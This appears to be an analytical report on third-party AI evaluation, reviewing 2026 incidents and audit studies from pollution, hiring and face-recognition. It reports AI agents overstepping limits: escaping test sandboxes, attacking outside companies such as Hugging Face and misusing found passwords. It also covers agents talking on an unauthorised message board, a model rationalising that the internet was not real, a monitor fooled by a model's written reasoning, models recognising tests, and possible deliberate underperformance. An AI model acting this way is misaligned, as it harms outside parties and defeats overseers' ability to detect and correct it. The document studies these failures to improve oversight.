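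Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent. If each run independently carried that risk, the invented evaluator's 20 attempts on the simulated network would have had an 82 per cent chance of including at least one attempted attack on an outsider. Anthropic's three breaches came from 6 of its 141,006 runs, but the two rates aren't comparable because AISI deliberately provided internet access and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones.

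### Can developers build a model safely before anyone audits it?

Apollo Research's account assumed that developers have a safe environment for building a system before auditors examine it. Apollo was thinking mainly of a model copying itself out of the developer's computers during training. Anthropic found no case of such copying in the three incidents it disclosed in July.

The assumption is weaker if it means that outsiders are safe until the audit. OpenAI traced much of its agents' behaviour to training runs in May and June, before the July tests began. The model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI never intended to release, so an auditor examining only models awaiting release would not have seen it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

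Apollo Research's security audits, which check among other things how well a developer has contained a system, might have caught some of these problems. The audits would have to take place before training or testing starts. They would also have to cover contractors, because the same outside company had built the tests in all of Anthropic's known breaches.

Testing itself creates some of the danger. To find out what a model can do, testers switch off safeguards and let it persist with difficult tasks. Anthropic said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did in the tests. An evaluator can reduce the danger by cutting the internet connection. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that AISI has decided to do this in future. But a test without the internet is less like real use, so a good result is less reassuring.

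Evaluators can also be targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key in March, which let them run public models at METR's expense, and had probed its systems in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information. It also made an initial search of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside. As evaluators get deeper access to developers' secrets, they will become more attractive to thieves, and developers will have to trust the evaluators' security as well as their own.

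### What researchers learned

Apollo Research expected evaluations to help safety research by letting developers try a technique, test the result and try again. It also thought that audits might delay some systems, which would give researchers more time. But it warned that, until their methods improved, auditors would often be able to say that a system was unsafe but not how to fix it.

The 2026 incidents produced findings that researchers can use. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. This suggests that test designers should give a model an acceptable way to stop, which takes much less work than building a stronger sandbox (a closed-off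 computing environment).

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a monitor flagged 1 per cent of a model's actions in the incidents when it could read the model's written reasoning, but about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The model's reasons for thinking its behaviour was acceptable apparently led the monitor to treat it as acceptable too. Any developer that uses this kind of monitor can learn from this weakness, whatever happens to the model Anthropic was testing.

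In November, Anthropic published a propensity test called Siren, which it ran on six models. It gave each model a routine maintenance task in a deliberately flawed sandbox and left something useful, such as a password, outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 per cent for the four newest models (Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026)).

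Anthropic also tried remedies. When it described the sandbox to the models and gave them six rules, the models left the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often. Giving them a tool for reporting the flaw to the people in charge reduced how often they left by 7 to 33 percentage points. These are the kind of results Apollo Research hoped for, since other developers can copy the remedies and check whether they work.

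It is harder to show that this research has lowered the risk. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, Anthropic's researchers had trouble explaining why the newer models behaved better. They saw misuse decline during the training of Mythos 5.2, but the newer models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. A training method that makes a model more careful is useful to everyone, but one that makes it better at spotting tests could increase the risk.

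### Persuading legislators and the public

Evaluators also hope that a striking result will persuade people with power over many developers. The sequence of events in 2026 fits this idea. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the heads of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluation after the incidents. The Indian Express described Amodei's September call for a slowdown as a response to the incidents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.

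But many people wanted compulsory testing before any of this happened. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in the spring of 2026, about three-quarters of Californians said the government should require tests of advanced models. Bauer-Kahan, who was behind California's auditor laws, said lawmakers had been moving towards that view for several years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that security worries had also led the White House to intervene before the end of July. The breaches may have helped the 2026 laws pass, but showing this would take better evidence, such as legislators who changed their votes. People were alarmed mostly by the break-ins, which would have been alarming without any test score.

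METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is a better example of a measurement that changed minds. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many people now expected AI to start improving itself sooner. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for one, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own estimates only slightly. All these people follow the subject closely, so their reactions are weak evidence of whether METR also persuaded legislators.

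Evaluators may be less persuasive if they seem to have something to gain. Leicht pointed out that the same donors fund many evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations. His example was Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, and was also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thought it had reduced support for the bill.

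Leicht would turn evaluators into ordinary companies with no stake in the politics, and let governments and civil society decide what to test. That would answer the charge that evaluators campaign for their own jobs. It would also make them depend more on their customers, so it would work only if governments and charities had enough money to be the main customers. If developers were the main customers, evaluators would have the familiar incentive to please them.

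### Do developers take more care when they expect scrutiny?

Apollo Research thought a developer facing an audit might be more cautious in training and releasing models, since failing the audit could cost it money or damage its reputation. Even the existence of auditors might increase safety slightly.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's fourth breach, in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in the July search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found the breach in a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious.

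Anthropic found the fourth breach because it was preparing for an outside review, though it might have found it anyway. This shows that expected scrutiny can improve a search for past problems, but there is no good evidence yet that expecting an audit has led a developer to train a model more carefully. Outsiders can't easily compare developers that expect scrutiny with those that don't, because the leading companies all expect some. Expected scrutiny could also have the opposite effect if a developer keeps fewer records because it expects auditors to read them.

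The late discovery also matters for a judgement METR made in March 2026, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for the January breach, which nobody had discovered yet. The breach happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but an absence of known incidents is only reassuring if somebody has looked for them properly.

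### One result, two readings

Test results may not settle arguments about how dangerous AI is, though evaluators often hope they will. People need a theory of how models work to interpret a result, and those with different theories may draw different conclusions from the same result.

Experts who agree about a model's risk can come to disagree after seeing the same test results, if they differ on how likely a dangerous model is to pass. Suppose two experts each think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and the model then behaves well in a test that every safe model would pass. The first thinks a dangerous model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, so she lowers her estimate to about 2 per cent. The second thinks a dangerous model would recognise the test and pass 95 per cent of the time, so he lowers his to 19 per cent. After the model passes three such tests, her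 estimate is below 0.1 per cent and his is still 18 per cent, if the tests' errors are independent.

Access to confidential information doesn't necessarily help. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report had "multiple plausible interpretations", METR wrote, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

Leicht's version is the "rabbit-duck problem", named after the drawing that looks like either animal. Worried readers see a dangerous ability where sceptics see an artificial prompt, and he thought both were often mistaken. A model that can do more things in general can also do more dangerous things, so a dangerous ability isn't much cause for alarm unless the model tends to use it or criminals can get access to it. But people outside the laboratory also give models strange instructions, and nobody should want to release a model that could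 start scheming because of one bad prompt.

The breaches led to the same kind of disagreement. Fortune (2026) emphasised that OpenAI's models were only trying to complete a task and had no malicious intent, while OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Both descriptions fit the records, in which some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and continued anyway. People who fear AI with hostile goals of its own will find that fairly reassuring, but those who fear AI that pursues a harmless goal without caring about the damage will find it very worrying.

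In July, Anthropic described its breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. According to noze, it later withdrew that description and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company was most concerned about recklessness in Mythos 5. That model had concluded early on that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet was real, but then rationalized that it wasn't.

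### Tests that narrow the disagreement

The most useful tests vary the condition that people are arguing about. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet, so a sceptic could reasonably attribute their behaviour to missing information. TecnoAndroid reported that when AISI later told Mythos 5 explicitly that a real person was involved, the model attacked just as often. This makes missing information a much less plausible explanation, at least for that model.

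Siren addresses the objection about artificial prompts differently. Some of its messages told the model to look everywhere or stressed that the task was urgent, but Anthropic excluded any wording that would have permitted the model to leave the sandbox. When Anthropic repeated the test with explicit rules, the models left the sandbox far less often. This supports the sceptics, because much of the behaviour did depend on what Anthropic had told the models. But even with the rules, Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of the scenarios, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

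Whether models recognise tests is harder to settle. The four newest models mentioned the possibility of a test in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 per cent for the two older ones. Researchers could compare how a model behaves when it mentions a test and when it doesn't, but the model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

Leicht wanted evaluators to emphasize propensity tests more, because it is harder to object that the testers asked the model to misbehave. For misuse, he wanted them to explain how much harm the model's help would add. In the invented case, "7 successes in 20" leaves room to argue about the simulator. An estimate of how many more companies a moderately skilled criminal could break into with the model's help would be less certain, but both sides would be arguing about the same question.

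### Alarming results as publicity

Evidence that a model is dangerous can help its developer impress customers and investors, because it is also evidence that the model is powerful. Leicht argued that developers encourage such results through the access they give evaluators and the findings they highlight when releasing a model. Journalists also favour such results. A model that schemed in 1 per cent of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that schemed in 50 per cent, so evaluators get little attention for measuring the rate more carefully.

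Leicht warned that people would trust evaluations less if they came to see them as part of the developers' publicity. The reaction to the breaches supports this warning. Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the companies had staged the breaches to show off their models. This is unlikely, because OpenAI had to pause training, delay its largest run and lock away the model responsible, and it had exposed itself to complaints from another company. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed, so Anthropic could probably have avoided attention for a while by saying nothing.

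An honest result can also be good for business. ETV Bharat noted that METR published its finding about faster progress while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. McCandlish said that Anthropic had started the project with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. Anthropic removed the details that could have helped its rivals, but the public still learned that its models were improving twice as fast, and an investor might welcome that news.

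Propensity tests can also serve as publicity, which slightly weakens Leicht's case for them. Anthropic's Siren results reflect badly on Mythos 5 but well on the models that replaced it. A good way to judge a developer's motives would be to see whether it gives as much prominence to a test in which its newest model did worse than its predecessor.

### Getting used to warnings

Leicht feared that people would get used to ignoring evaluation results that led to no action. If results show that current models are seriously dangerous, Leicht argued, evaluators should be demanding that developers stop. If results show only where the technology is heading, evaluators should avoid presenting them as a current danger, or people will discount the later warnings that matter. Running more evaluations could therefore do harm if nobody acts on the results.

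Warnings had become frequent enough for people to get used to them. METR had collected 44 cases of leading developers' agents doing things their users hadn't wanted, escaping from tests or making up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. In early July, after agents had caused an outage, the security team fixed the immediate faults and let the cybersecurity tests resume.

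That looks like habituation, but OpenAI said the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the communication between agents was. If so, the warning never reached the people who could have acted on it, and better internal reporting would help more than stronger warnings. Both explanations may be partly true, since staff who regularly see models cheat in small ways have less reason to report one more case.

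The reaction to the breaches counts against Leicht's argument. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, AISI ended its tests, and developers paused some training. Nobody treated AISI's incident as routine, even though AISI was the third organisation in about two weeks to disclose one and Willison introduced the news with "It happened again".

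People might still get used to test scores, which cause less alarm than break-ins. METR's finding about faster progress caused much discussion, and within days Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold but announced no slowdown. If nothing goes badly wrong in the following year, sceptics will be able to use METR's finding in the way Leicht feared.

However, the breaches have weakened one argument that Leicht imagined opponents of regulation making, which was that evaluators had worried about o1 and it had done no harm. Less than two years after OpenAI released o1, models were breaking into real companies without anyone telling them to. Evaluators can now claim to have been right if they presented their early results as a warning about later models, but not if they presented them as proof of immediate danger.

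## Evidence from pollution, hiring and face-recognition audits

Most of what outsiders know about how AI developers respond to evaluators comes from single events at one or two companies, where it is hard to tell what would have happened without the evaluator. Studies of other kinds of audit allow better comparisons. In India, economists changed who paid the auditors of some factories but not others. New York City required employers to audit their hiring software, and researchers looked for the results. Other researchers published the error rates of named face-analysis products, then retested the products six months later.

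### Changing who pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced compulsory yearly audits for heavily polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

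Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement over two years. Their experiment covered 473 factories. They picked about half at random and changed four things there:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
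3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also repeated some readings at the other factories, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

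The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the central fund paid them. So the improvement can't be explained by honest firms taking the new jobs and dishonest ones keeping the old.

Pollution was also lower at the factories with the new arrangement, by 0.21 standard deviations on average about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The overall estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty factories. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduced it by almost half.

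The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, from 57 per cent, and the rise could be due to chance. Many factories were so far over the limits that they could cut their pollution a good deal and still break the law. At factories whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere, the average repeat reading for one common measure of water pollution was 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. The average improvement for water pollution, 0.30 standard deviations, would lower that reading by about 60 milligrams per litre, which would still be more than four times the limit.

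The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a factory was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a factory was more than ten times over.

### What the Gujarat result means for AI auditors

The experiment tested whether auditors report what they find and whether companies respond when they do. The reporting results strongly support Apollo Research's worry about developers choosing their own auditors. The evidence on companies' responses supports a narrower claim, that companies reduce pollution when an honest report goes to a regulator known to punish them. Most AI evaluators report to the developer or the public, neither of which has regulatory powers such as cutting off a company's electricity.

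The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues thought some of the changes would fail on their own. Auditors can still compete to be lenient if a central fund pays them but factories still choose their auditors. If auditors get higher fees but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. By refusing developers' money, METR copies only part of the arrangement, because Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their embedded evaluators.

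The repeat readings would be the hardest part to copy. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney two weeks later and show that the first reading was wrong. But if an AI model hides its ability in a hacking test, and does so again when a second evaluator reruns it, both evaluators will get the same wrong answer and an accuracy bonus would reward them for it.

The misconduct would probably differ too. Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, whereas an AI evaluator who wants to please a developer is more likely to soften a sentence or skip a week of elicitation. A second team would notice the skipped week only if it worked harder than the first. This makes the incentive harder to observe but doesn't weaken it.

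Duflo and colleagues raised two other differences that apply to AI. Auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when a market has only a few of them, although Duflo and colleagues doubted that this was enough, given the recent history of American finance. A regulator may also have to assign auditors for more than a year at a time if they need a long time to learn how a client works. An AI auditor who has to understand a developer's training methods, monitoring and internal records clearly needs that time.

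### Twice the inspections, little more compliance

The same team ran a second experiment with the Gujarat regulator, this time on government inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at some factories and had the regulator assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator in the experiment was more than twice as likely to inspect these factories and to cite them for violations, but no more likely to find the extreme polluters. They also estimated that the average inspection in this group cost a factory about half as much as an ordinary inspection, because fewer of the random visits reached a factory facing severe penalties.

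The regulator already had a rough idea of which factories polluted most. When inspectors chose where to go, half the factories got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Suppose 5 of 100 factories are extreme polluters. Twenty random inspections will reach only one of them on average, but inspectors with a good idea of which factories these are could visit all five several times with the same number of inspections.

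To measure the value of that knowledge, Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and simulated other ways of assigning inspections. In the simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this result depends on the model's assumptions. They also found that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce pollution further.

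This experiment tested whether more detection leads to more compliance, and the result depended on what the inspectors detected. Doubling the number of citations did little to increase compliance when most were for violations that the regulator didn't punish severely. For the same reason, the number of AI evaluations, or of problems they find, is a poor measure of success. An evaluator could double its output by reporting small flaws that developers can fix quickly.

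The lesson about targeting applies differently to AI. A regulator could inspect every leading developer because there are so few, but it would still have to choose which models and training runs to examine. Random checks of models awaiting release would have missed the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. AI inspectors would also have much less experience than Gujarat's inspectors, who could draw on years of visits to similar factories. If AI inspectors looked only where earlier problems had been, they might do worse than random selection.

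### New York's compulsory audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, tested whether employers would get audits if the law required them. The law covers software that scores or recommends people for jobs and promotions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants they use the software.

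The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software recommends 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The formula is simple, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) pointed out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer's three duties don't include ending the use of software that does badly, although discrimination may still break other laws.

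Few employers posted audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had students check 391 employers, and the students found posted audits for only 18. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for all audits published up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

But the other 373 employers in the first study had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it and decided that the law didn't apply to them, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The law applies if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. A company whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight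 can argue that it is exempt. An outsider would have to know how the recruiters make decisions to prove otherwise.

The employer judges whether it is covered, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered". An employer that gets a bad audit result in private has a reason to decide that it never needed an audit, so the published results may make hiring software look fairer than it is.

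### When the regulator misses violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The city department responsible had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff rechecked the same 32, much as the engineering colleges had rechecked the work of Gujarat's auditors, and found at least 17 potential violations.

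DLA Piper gives some reasons. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline were misrouted and never reached the department. Applicants also can't easily complain about software if the employer hasn't told them it uses any. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

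According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year could cost an employer about $550,000, more than half of Illinois's maximum first fine for a leading AI developer. That is a serious penalty for many employers, but it doesn't deter those who expect the city not to notice the violation.

It should be easier to tell which AI developers are covered. California and Illinois define large developers by their revenue and the computing power they use, and most people in the field could name nearly all of them, so a missing audit in Illinois would be easy to notice from 2028. But enforcement could easily be worse. The New York reviewers only had to compare a published summary with a list of requirements, and still missed most of the apparent problems. Illinois officials will receive redacted reports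 about whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and will need far more expertise to tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

The studies of Local Law 144 provide little evidence about whether audits make hiring fairer, because they counted documents and violations, not hiring decisions. They do show that a law requiring audits does not guarantee that audits happen. Anyone relying on Apollo Research's first assumption therefore needs evidence that companies comply, in addition to the statute itself.

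### Publishing the names of companies

Publicity may work without any law. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit from the MIT Media Lab, tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products got 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women wrong. For lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's product made no errors and IBM's got 0.3 per cent wrong.

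The researchers had warned the three companies privately in December 2017, without naming them in the draft, and named them publicly the following February. IBM released a new version 66 days after the warning, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller company. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

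| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

All three named companies had narrowed the gap, and their products had become more accurate overall. Raji and Buolamwini thought that naming several competitors at once had helped, since none would want to be the only one that hadn't fixed the problem. Customers could easily understand the results. VentureBeat reported that Amazon's software mistook darker-skinned women for men 31 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for Microsoft's.

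This is good evidence that the named companies responded to the audit, because they released new versions and two of them referred to it when they did. It is weaker evidence about how much the publicity achieved. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too. The researchers added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had already engaged publicly with the first audit, so the companies weren't chosen at random. With three companies in one group and two in the other, a single unusual company could change the result.

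IBM's case also shows how a company can dispute a result. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. Both figures could be correct, but the higher one is more relevant to a customer whose software has to label every photograph.

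A better score on this test didn't mean that face recognition had become fair in general. The US standards agency, NIST, later examined 189 programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. Trying to fix the problem with more varied training data could also do harm. IBM collected photographs for this purpose from the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

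### Why publicity may work less well on AI developers

The face-analysis companies had a commercial reason to fix the problem, because making fewer mistakes improved their products. An AI developer has a similar reason to fix a chatbot that invents facts. But if an evaluator finds that a model is good at hacking, the developer may have to delay the model or restrict who uses it, and so lose sales. The finding may even attract customers, as Leicht warned. Publicity should therefore work best on flaws that customers dislike, which don't include many of the most dangerous abilities.

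The face-recognition researchers also had easier access. They used the products as any software developer could, so no company could refuse them or edit their report. An evaluator can test a released AI model the same way, but needs the developer's cooperation to test a model that only the developer's staff can use. An evaluator who expects to need that cooperation again may report its findings less bluntly.

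The researchers could also compare several companies on one set of photographs with known answers. Evaluators could create similar competition by running the same hidden tests on every leading model and publishing the results together. But a low score for dangerous abilities doesn't prove that a model is safe, and a company could improve its ranking by making its model underperform on the tests.

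### Small numbers and unmeasured harm

Evidence about averages is less useful when there are only a few companies. In Gujarat, the reform barely changed pollution across the cleaner three-quarters of the range, but it was still worthwhile because the dirtiest factories cut theirs. With five or six AI developers, a reform could improve the average without changing the most reckless company. If that company can cause a catastrophe alone, the average is the wrong measure of risk.

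All three fields also had something to measure before a disaster. Pollution occurs every day, and hiring software makes thousands of decisions a year. Nobody can count AI catastrophes in the same way, and there may be no useful number until after one has happened. Researchers can measure whether paying AI evaluators differently changes their reports, and perhaps whether developers then delay more releases, but they would have to infer the effect on catastrophic risk.

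The finding most likely to carry over to AI evaluation is that the same auditing firms reported differently when somebody else paid them and checked their work. It concerns how people respond to incentives and doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. Duflo and colleagues estimated, very tentatively, that their reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including some of the equipment that factories bought to reduce pollution. An AI developer that delays a major model may lose many millions of dollars, so it has much more reason to pressure its evaluator, and a regulator would need much larger penalties to make it respond.

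## How the assumptions can be tested

Only five or six companies train the most advanced AI models, so nobody can simply repeat the Gujarat experiment on them. Researchers can still check most of the assumptions behind AI evaluation if they turn each one into a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

### Predictions that could fail

The claim that developers act on evaluation results is hard to test because almost any outcome fits it. A developer that delays a launch has acted, and one that launches on time can say it considered the result and found the risk acceptable. A testable version would specify which results it covers, what an outsider would see, and by when. For example, researchers could predict that developers will delay, restrict or cancel a release within 60 days of at least five of the next ten concerning results that outside evaluators report. If developers do so after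 only three, the prediction was wrong. Researchers have to set the threshold before the results come in, because otherwise they could always choose one that fits.

The table covers Apollo Research's eight assumptions, followed by four more that must hold for testing to lower risk. The cut-offs are suggestions, and "now" means December 2026.

| Assumption | Prediction | Data needed | Refuting result | Earliest date |
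|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law makes developers accept independent audits | Every developer covered by the Illinois law publishes an audit in the first yearly cycle | The state's list of covered developers; published reports | A covered developer publishes nothing | 2028 for the first reports; early 2029 for a missing one |
| Law makes somebody act on a concerning result | The European Commission requires changes within six months whenever its own evaluation raises serious concern | Commission evaluations and decisions | Serious concern and no required change | Now |
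| Work on current systems carries over, without sudden jumps | Weaker forms of a dangerous ability appear at least one model earlier | Scores of successive models on the same tests | A model crosses a threshold though the previous one showed no sign of the ability | Now |
| Audits are affordable and fast enough | Most audits finish before the developer replaces the model | Costs; dates of access, report, release and replacement | Most reports describe models that the developer has already replaced | Now for voluntary reviews; 2028 for Illinois |
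| Developers can contain a system before an audit | No agent breaks into outside systems during training or testing | Searches of old transcripts, checked by an outsider | One confirmed breach | Now |
| Few organisations can build the most powerful systems | No more than ten companies train models with over 10^26 operations by 2028 | Illinois disclosure statements; estimates for other companies | An eleventh company | From January 2027 |
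| Interpretability improves enough | Auditors who can study a model's inner workings find more planted flaws than those who can't | Repeated auditing games | No advantage in several games | Now |
| Developers do not train models to pass | Models look about as safe on hidden tests as on known tests of equal difficulty | Tests that no developer has seen | Models look much safer on the known tests | 2027, if an evaluator builds the hidden tests |
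| Tests detect danger | Testers find 70 per cent of planted flaws and clear most sound models | Auditing games that include sound models | Testers do no better than guessing | Now |
| Evaluators report without distortion | Auditors reach equally severe conclusions whoever pays them | Pairs of audits of the same model | Developer-paid reports are consistently milder | 2027, if somebody funds the pairs |
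| Developers act on results | Developers carry out at least half of the responses they registered before the test | A register of planned responses; later conduct | They carry out fewer than half | 2027, if developers agree to register |
| The action lowers the risk | Attackers succeed less often after the change and have no equally useful model to switch to | Repeated attacks by outside testers; tests of rival models | Attackers succeed as often as before, or switch | Now |

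The 2026 breaches have already refuted the table's containment prediction. Apollo Research's narrower assumption, about models copying themselves during training, needs a separate prediction.

The number of developers could also change quickly. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These figures count models rather than developers, and 200 models from six companies would be much easier to audit than 50 models from 50 companies.

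Forecasts of a model's future abilities are easy to check. Before a training run ends, an evaluator can publish a range that it thinks has an 80 per cent chance of containing the model's score on a hacking test. If about eight in ten such ranges contain the score, the forecasts deserve some trust. But Barnett and Thiergart warned that there may be few generations of models before dangerous ones appear, which would leave little time to build a track record.

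### What Illinois will reveal

From January 2027, Illinois requires disclosure statements that will give the state a list of companies that accept that the law covers them. Researchers studying New York's hiring law had no such list. Compulsory audits start in January 2028. A company that receives its audit report on the last day of that year has 30 days to publish it, so nobody will know whether it met the deadline until the end of January 2029. The state's first annual report on safety incidents is due on 1 January 2029, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), a technology vendor's summary of the law.

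How much the audits reveal depends on their scope. Levi and colleagues say they cover the developer's obligations under the Act, whereas DLA Piper (2026) says they cover only the section on safety frameworks. Lawyers also disagree about which version of the report the state receives. Levi and colleagues say developers send it the redacted version, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the state gets the full version. Officials could check the redactions only if they had the full report.

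The first published audits may also make auditing look less effective than it is. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a private trial audit before the law requires an audit, so that they can fix any problems. A company that follows this advice might fix eight problems in 2027 and publish a nearly clean report in 2028. To outsiders, the 2028 audit would seem to have changed almost nothing, even though the company fixed the eight problems because it expected that audit.

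### Multiplying the links

A simple calculation shows why testing only one link can mislead. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose tests detect a dangerous model with probability 0.7, the evaluator reports the finding without distortion with probability 0.8, the developer acts with probability 0.3, and the action works with probability 0.6. The chance that all four things happen is:

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

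The table follows 100 dangerous models through these steps, then shows what happens if detection rises to 0.9 or action rises to 0.6.

| Models remaining after each step | Starting case | Detection 0.9 | Action 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests detect the danger | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| The evaluator reports it without distortion | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| The developer acts | 17 | 22 | 34 |
| The action works | 10 | 13 | 20 |

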